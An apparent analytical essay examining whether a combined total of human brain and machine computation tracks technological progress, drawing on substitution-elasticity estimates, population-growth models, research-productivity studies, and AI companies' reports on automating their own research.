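The combined total rises about 500-fold in every row, but σ alone determines whether research effort rises with it or barely doubles. The value of σ matters more than the brain weight, which mostly changes the dates, because when σ is below 1, machines alone can't raise effort past a fixed limit.

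A low elasticity has its own problem over long periods, because the result depends heavily on when people and machines are assumed to matter equally. If they mattered equally in 1986 and σ is 0.5, the 270,000-fold growth in machine computation by 2007 less than doubled the world's research effort. If they mattered equally in 2007, effort in 1986 was about 135,000 times lower than in 2007, which is implausible. A low σ may well hold for the next few years in one industry, where people and machines have settled roles, but over decades people find new uses for the machines.

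### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for research at leading AI companies. Their σ measures how well thinking, whether by humans or AI, can replace the computing that these companies use for experiments. They did not estimate how well AI replaces human thinking; their model adds AI researchers to human ones, as in Whitfill's formula for effective labour. The model therefore treats machines used as researchers separately from machines used as equipment for experiments, while the combined total adds the two together.

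Whether more thinking can replace experiments is an open question. Researchers with more time could design better experiments, drop the hopeless ones early and learn more from small ones. But they may still have to run a large, expensive test to find out whether an idea works.

The data come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing from rental rates for AI chips. Their method relies on companies choosing the cheapest mix of staff and computing. When chips become cheaper relative to wages, a company will use more computing per employee, and σ measures by how much:

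ln(computing ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant

If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing, computing per employee roughly triples when σ is 0.5 and rises tenfold when σ is 1.

This equation gave an estimate of 2.58, which corresponds to a 380-fold rise and implies that computing and researchers can easily substitute for each other. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data.

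Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing as an input with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research computing divided by the computing used to train the company's models. They did this because testing an idea on a model close to the largest ones takes more computing as AI models grow, so the same chips can run fewer such tests. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

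The two results conflict because the price of a unit of computing fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a shrinking share of their money on staff. Depending on which price is used, this can be read as companies switching to computing as it became cheaper, or as companies paying more for experiments they could not do without.

Further checks did not decisively favour either version. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or below in all of them. The other estimate was less stable, falling to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They described these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements.

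The data on research computing are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu took a one-to-three ratio of research to training computing from press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending and applied it to every company in every year. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out, since the method depends only on changes. But dividing research computing by training computing then gives the same number of near-frontier experiments for every company and year, so the data contain no variation in the quantity the second version is about. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

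### What depends on the answer

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI that improves its own software could cause explosive growth without more chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms A improves according to

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × effort^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ describes how existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to A, so the exponent on A becomes φ + λ. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments limits effort, and the exponent is φ.

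In both cases, growth becomes explosive if the exponent exceeds 1, which is Moravec's condition. If φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.8, for example, the exponent is 1.1 when σ is above 1 and 0.3 when σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that φ alone exceeds 1, because then a constant number of human researchers could produce explosive growth without any AI.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already challenged a step in this argument. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, so effort does too, and the exponent is φ + λ for any σ.

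This reply fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to train larger models. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the previous ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Such a fall would also undermine Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which treats that number as constant. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of innovations that have a greater effect on larger models. If so, small experiments could miss the most valuable ideas.

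Before Whitfill and Wu published, the argument relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI had cited a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. By Forethought's calculation, unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress in AI software only about sixfold at that value. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. Studies of factories usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of two, not a thousand, and they measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Long-run estimates are also closer to 1. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

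Forethought guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and puts the chance of a software explosion despite limited computing at 10 to 40 percent. Its guess for σ depends heavily on an untested judgement that a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold is implausible. Forethought argues that the exact value within its range makes little difference early on, but after a thousandfold increase in AI researchers, effort has risen 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1.

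Whitfill has since co-authored two works that play down the 2025 estimates. Cunningham and colleagues call them "inconclusive", and Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate needs experiments because the existing data are less reliable than most people realise. An AI company could randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and computing and compare what they achieve. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as using AI agents in place of the extra staff. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

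### When people and AI do add up

None of this tests whether AI can replace human thinking in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a condition for that. He divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and measures AI's contribution in researcher-equivalents. People and AI add up exactly if

share of tasks AI can do ≥ AI ÷ (people + AI)

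While AI is scarce relative to the tasks it can do, people have to help with those tasks. Each extra AI researcher frees a person to do something else, so it is worth one human researcher. Once AI does all the tasks it can do, people work only on the rest, where more AI can't help.

If AI supplies nine times as much research labour as people do, adding the two gives a total of 10 times the human labour. This total is correct only if AI can do at least 90 percent of the tasks. If AI can do half of them and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives 4.2, and even unlimited AI labour would raise the total only to 5.9. He took the 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI and considers any value from 0 to 0.83 possible.

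The share of tasks is hard to observe. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but Tadepalli says it has published only aggregate results. He therefore estimates how fast the share is growing from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete.

Like Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. For that to happen, AI must learn new tasks quickly enough, and the computation it needs for tasks it can already do must fall quickly enough. His central estimates meet both conditions, but the second only barely, since each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and the threshold is 2. When he varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases, though he warns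 against reading this as a probability. His results are compatible with the finding that the feedback is still too weak today, because his test concerns where the process eventually leads.

If such an acceleration happened, the combined total in operations per second would stay flat because the number of people and chips would not increase, but a total in worker-equivalents would rise because each chip would do the work of more and more researchers.

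## Whether the total has tracked measured progress

To check whether the combined total has tracked technological progress, a forecaster needs a series that measures progress without counting computation. The usual candidates are output per head, total factor productivity and the performance of individual technologies, but none of them is good.

Output per head does not reliably track technological progress. It rises when a poor country installs machines that rich countries have used for decades, even though nobody has invented anything. For most of history, it stayed level while technology advanced. Until about 1800, better farming mainly increased the population, and people remained about as poor as their grandparents had been.

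Total factor productivity is what remains of economic growth after economists subtract the effect of extra workers and extra capital. It therefore includes every error in the other figures, along with the effects of changes in law and management that have little to do with technology. It also doesn't show where an invention came from. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, points out that Belgium is rich because its skills and institutions let it use other countries' inventions. A fair test therefore has to cover the whole world, or regions that had no contact with each other.

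Progress in a single technology is easier to measure, for example by counting the transistors on a chip or weighing the maize from a field. But people tend to keep long records of things that kept improving, and combining these measures requires deciding how much a better chip counts against a better vaccine. Chip density is also a poor check on the machine term because denser chips are faster, so the two would rise together even if computers contributed nothing to research.

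### People and progress before 1960

Before computers, the combined total grew exactly as fast as population, whatever weight is assigned to each brain. If the total tracks progress, technology should have advanced faster when there were more people.

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation in which population growth rises with population. It fitted population estimates spanning about two thousand years and gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that Kremer assumes was a joke.

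Kremer supplied an economic argument for the curve. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can then use, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If population also rises until income per head is back at its old level, it grows in step with technology. Together, these assumptions give

population growth rate = constant × population

Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. In the best fit, population grew by 0.524 percent a year for every billion people alive. For 1900, when there were 1.6 billion people, the formula gives growth of 0.85 percent a year, and the actual rate over the next two decades was 0.83 percent. Over the whole record, population size accounts for 92 percent of the variation in population growth rates.

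This is weaker support for the combined total than it looks, because population is used to measure both the amount of thinking and the progress it produced. Anything else that sped up population growth would produce the same line. Kremer's comparison of societies that had no contact with each other is less open to this objection. Societies that started with more land, and therefore more people, had faster growth in both technology and population. But larger territories probably also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain the faster growth.

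### The break around 1960

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Kremer's formula gives annual growth of more than 4 percent for today's population of 8.3 billion.

Kremer explains the slowdown in population growth by arguing that people became rich enough to want fewer children. If he is right, a larger population could still produce more technology, even though technology had stopped increasing the population. Population rose from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 5.3 billion in 1990, so the growth rate of technology should have doubled. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1992 that productivity growth had been constant or falling since the war. This is stronger evidence against the human term than the slowdown in population growth, because it concerns progress itself.

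Jones proposed that discoveries become harder to make as technology advances. In the equation from the previous section, this means that φ, the effect of existing technology on new discoveries, is below 1. Long-run progress then depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and the rate of progress would decline in a large but constant population.

A million years of population data can't settle which version is right, because the two are nearly indistinguishable in it. If land accounts for a tenth of output, Kremer's original rule makes population growth proportional to population, while setting φ to 0 makes it proportional to population to the power 0.9. Kremer's estimates of this power run from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the latest ones. The rules differ, however, on whether a constant population can keep technology growing at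 a constant rate.

Kremer also had trouble establishing that a break had occurred. When he gave long periods more weight, because random shocks average out over them, he found little evidence of a break in 1970. Without the weights, he found one in 1960. He had only three decades of data after 1960, and another three decades of slowing growth have since removed most of the doubt that a break occurred.

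Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, replaced population with the world's total output, which he considers a better sign of the capacity to innovate. He fitted an equation to a series running from 10,000 BC to 2019. The equation allows growth to speed up as the economy gets larger, and includes random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years.

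Roodman then checked how well the model would have predicted each figure from the ones before it. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the model's simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be more evenly scattered. The model fits well overall, but it misses both the industrial revolution and the recent slowdown, the two changes of pace a forecaster would most want it to predict.

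### Early data and the shape of the graph

The earliest figures in these series are close to guesses. Hanson (2000) notes that Edward Deevey's prehistoric estimates, which Kremer used, never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and cite no other sources. Roodman's series starts later, but its figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so before then his output series adds little evidence beyond the population series.

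Kremer's result is fairly robust to errors in the population data. If the estimate for some date is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast. Random errors therefore make small populations seem to grow quickly, which works against his conclusion that growth rises with population. Dropping the data from before 200 BC changes his constant only from 0.524 to 0.537. Three other sets of estimates, by historians and demographers, also show growth rising with population, although one gives a constant of 0.82.

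The way people draw these graphs is a bigger problem. To make such growth look like a straight line, Roodman plots output against the number of years remaining until 2047, with 1,000, 100 and 10 years before that date equally far apart. On this scale, 1960 to 2019 takes up 19 percent of the width of a graph that starts in 10,000 BC. With an end date of 2020, those years would take up 44 percent, and with 2100, only 11 percent. The choice of end date can make the same slowdown look like a historic break or a small fluctuation at the edge of the graph. Plotting growth against the size of the population or economy avoids the problem because it needs no end date.

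### Computing and the world economy

Hilbert and López found that general-purpose computing capacity grew nine times as fast as the world economy between 1986 and 2007. That implies the economy grew about 6.4 percent a year, a rate so high that it probably includes inflation. At that rate, the economy grew less than fourfold in 21 years.

Progress can't have been proportional to machine computation, whether progress means the level of technology or the speed at which it improves. Computing capacity grew about 15,000-fold between 1986 and 2007. If the level of technology were proportional to computing capacity, output should have grown by the same factor. If the speed of progress were proportional to it, economic growth of 3 percent a year in 1986 would have become 45,000 percent a year by 2007.

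This result is weak evidence about the combined total, which grew by only 34 percent over those years if a brain counts as 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a brain counted as 3 × 10¹⁰, low enough for machines to supply half of the total in 2007, the total would still have grown less than threefold. The world economy's growth rate can vary by that much between a good year and a bad one, so we can't tell from this period whether adding machine computation to human computation improves the measure.

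### More researchers, the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested a narrower kind of input, the number of researchers. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. Doubling the density of computer chips on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the pace of doubling has stayed about the same, each researcher now contributes about an eighteenth as much, a decline of about 6 percent a year over 45 years.

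They found the same pattern in agriculture and in the economy as a whole. A Slate Star Codex post about an earlier version of the paper reports that crop research grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1 percent a year. Across the economy, researchers' productivity fell by a factor of about 25 over ninety years.

Some readers object that Bloom and colleagues compare the percentage growth in transistors with the absolute number of researchers. The numbers of transistors and researchers both grow exponentially, so comparing them directly might show no decline in research productivity. Michael Webb, a co-author of the paper, answered that a discovery typically improves a chip by a percentage. For example, a material that lets 5 percent more transistors fit on a chip does so whether the chip had a hundred before or a million.

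The objection is also inconsistent with the data. If each researcher added a fixed number of transistors, 18 times as many researchers would add 18 times as many transistors a year. With density doubling every two years, the number added each year grew about 6 million-fold in 45 years. Chip progress was therefore much faster than this rule predicts, though much slower than the other proportional rule predicts.

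Slate Star Codex accepts the figures but denies that they show a fault in modern science. If growth had kept pace with the number of researchers, an economy growing at 2 percent in 1930 would now be growing at 50 percent a year. The post argues that we should have expected steady growth from exponentially rising effort, because people make the easy discoveries first. This explanation doesn't make the combined total a better guide to progress, because a forecaster who expects the rate of progress to double whenever the total doubles is making the prediction that the post calls absurd.

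A diminishing-returns exponent can rescue a looser version of the claim. If researchers don't get in each other's way, the equation with φ produces steady growth when

growth of research effort = (1 − φ) × growth of technology

For chips, research effort grew by about 6.4 percent a year and density by 35 percent, so 1 − φ is 0.19. In the American economy, research rose 25-fold over ninety years, or 3.6 percent a year. If output grew by 2 percent a year, 1 − φ is 1.8. Therefore φ is about 0.8 for chips, which means earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and −0.8 for the economy, which means they make later ones harder.

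Progress follows research effort in both cases if φ is chosen to fit, but this is no evidence that effort drives progress, because any two steadily growing series have some ratio between their growth rates. The exponent is informative only when the growth of the input changes and progress changes by the predicted amount. The input also has to be the right one. World population only doubled between 1970 and 2015, so for population to explain chip density, each 1 percent increase in population would have to raise density by about 22 percent.

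### People and computing in one equation

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tested people and machines together, for progress in AI alone. Their equation multiplies the two inputs:

Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

Y is progress, K is the stock of computing and L is the number of people. A is a constant that accounts for the units and anything else that affects productivity.

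To estimate K, they took US investment in computers each year, divided it by the price of one FLOP/s, and subtracted the equipment that wore out or became obsolete. For L, they used the number of Americans employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. They measured progress using AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, a language test, an image-recognition test, and their own index, which combines thousands of AI benchmarks.

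They set α from wage data rather than fitting it to the AI data. In 2017, wages made up about 80 percent of the value added by American research and development companies, which implies an α of 0.2 for computing under standard economic theory. With this value, doubling the computing stock raises progress by 15 percent, while doubling the number of people raises it by 74 percent. They fitted only one number to each series, A, which moves the predicted curve up or down. The equation accounts for 93 percent of the variation in patents, 88 percent in papers, and between 66 and 79 percent in the other measures.

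High percentages like these are common when two series both rise over several decades, even if they are unrelated. Fixing α beforehand makes the test harder to pass, because the predicted curve could have had the wrong slope.

The equation was wrong for the recent past. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the full period, but Douglas and Verstyuk's benchmark index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing has grown, whereas their equation assumes it stayed constant. As evidence, they note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of total US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. But with α at 0.2, a sixfold increase in computing raises progress by only 43 percent, while the benchmark index would have risen at least 16-fold over those twelve years.

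The total matches the benchmarks better on the assumption that AI computing grew as fast as the computation used to train landmark AI models, which doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. Progress would then double every 2.5 years, as the benchmarks did. But the assumption makes the fit worse for papers, and it was introduced after the mismatch was known, so it needs a new test.

The result for papers and patents is also incomplete, because it leaves out growth in the number of computer scientists. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that computing doubled every two years and these outputs every ten, which is the five-to-one ratio that an α of 0.2 predicts if only computing grows. If the number of computer scientists doubled every twenty years, the equation would make papers double about every seven years instead of ten.

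Because the equation multiplies people and computing, counting brains in a different unit changes only the constant A, so no brain weight is needed. The product can also grow very differently from the sum. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, each counted as 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its computers grow from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The sum rises by 10 percent, while the product, with an α of 0.2, rises tenfold. AI progressed quickly during years when the combined total barely moved, which is easier to explain with a product than with a sum.

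The table shows how much each measure of progress grew for every 1 percent of growth in an input. Each row attributes all the progress to that one input, so the figures are rough.

| Measure of progress | Input | Growth per 1 percent of input |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density since the early 1970s | Chip researchers | 5.4 percent |
| US economy since 1930, growing 2 percent a year | All US researchers | 0.55 percent |
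| World economy, 1986 to 2007 | General-purpose computing | 0.14 percent |
| AI papers and patents | US computing stock | 0.2 percent |
| AI benchmark index | US computing stock | 0.7 to 0.8 percent |

Forecasters have no single exponent for converting a total into progress. Even for AI measured against the same stock of computing, the exponent varies by a factor of about four.

### Evidence from inside an AI company

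Machines now supply enough computation to have a noticeable effect, at least in AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

The effect on speed is smaller than the growth in that share might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report says AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but that the company doesn't believe the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

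These two findings are consistent. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 35 percent faster. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work. Even then, the remaining human steps could limit the speedup. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing more of it.

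Simple addition predicts a much larger speed-up, unless each brain counts as more than 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose Anthropic has 5,000 researchers and engineers, and half of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 were for research. If it used only 1 percent of that half to run Claude as a research assistant, Claude would supply ten times as much computation as the staff's brains during working hours. Research should then be 11 times as fast as without Claude. For the prediction to fall below a doubling, each brain would have to count as more than 10¹⁶ operations per second. The staff number and the 1 percent are assumptions, but a company could repeat the calculation with its own figures and get a brain weight based on observed research instead of neurons.

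Anthropic's estimate of its own speed is also consistent with the finding of Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is still too weak to sustain itself. Two of those researchers explain in a note for METR (2026) that they study this feedback to find out whether AI capabilities will grow even faster than in the past five years. They add that people define "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, which has caused a lot of confusion. Anyone testing a total risks similar confusion, because faster coding, more capable AI and faster economic growth are different outcomes, and a measure may predict one without the others.

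The spread of research across the economy may matter as much as its total amount. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how discoveries in one sector help research in others and how higher output funds more research. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere. This result comes from a model and is not evidence that the world works this way. But if the model is right, two worlds with the same combined total could progress at very different speeds, depending on which fields use the machines.

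### A test to fix in advance

The evidence so far comes from people who chose their measures after seeing much of the data. Anyone building the combined total could run a better test by publishing a prediction now, with every choice fixed, and checking it in three years.

The input could be the science-only total, with people counted during working hours and machines at their peak 8-bit speed. The outcome should be a basket of measures of technology outside computing, such as crop yields, battery energy per kilogram and solar panel efficiency. Chip density and AI benchmarks don't belong in the basket, because more computation improves them directly. The builder would publish the list and each item's weight along with the prediction.

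An exponent from earlier data would link the two. Suppose the basket had improved by 2 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by 4.4 percent, before machines made up much of the total. Each 1 percent of growth in the total would then predict 0.46 percent of progress. If machine computation keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the predictions for the end of 2029, compared with the end of 2026, are as follows:

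| Version of the total | Growth of the total | Predicted level of the basket, 2026 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain weight 10¹³ | 18-fold | 3.7 |
| Brain weight 10¹⁵ | 16-fold | 3.6 |
| Brain weight 10¹⁷ | 2.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Researchers only, no machines | 1.14-fold | 1.06 |

If chip production slows, the builder would put the actual total into the same formula, without changing the exponent.

The builder must also specify a delay between growth in the total and the progress it predicts. Research done in 2027 may not improve harvests by 2029, and without a stated delay, anyone can excuse a failed prediction by saying it hasn't come true yet. With a delay of five years, the total's roughly fivefold growth between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026 should make the basket about twice as good between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

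To allow for chance, as Roodman's check does, the builder would simulate many possible outcomes from the basket's past ups and downs and publish the range that contains 90 percent of them for each row of the table. The measure fails if the actual figure falls below that range for every brain weight. With no delay, it would probably fail if the basket improved by only 6 percent by the end of 2029, because counting researchers alone would have predicted that figure and adding the machines would have made the forecast worse.
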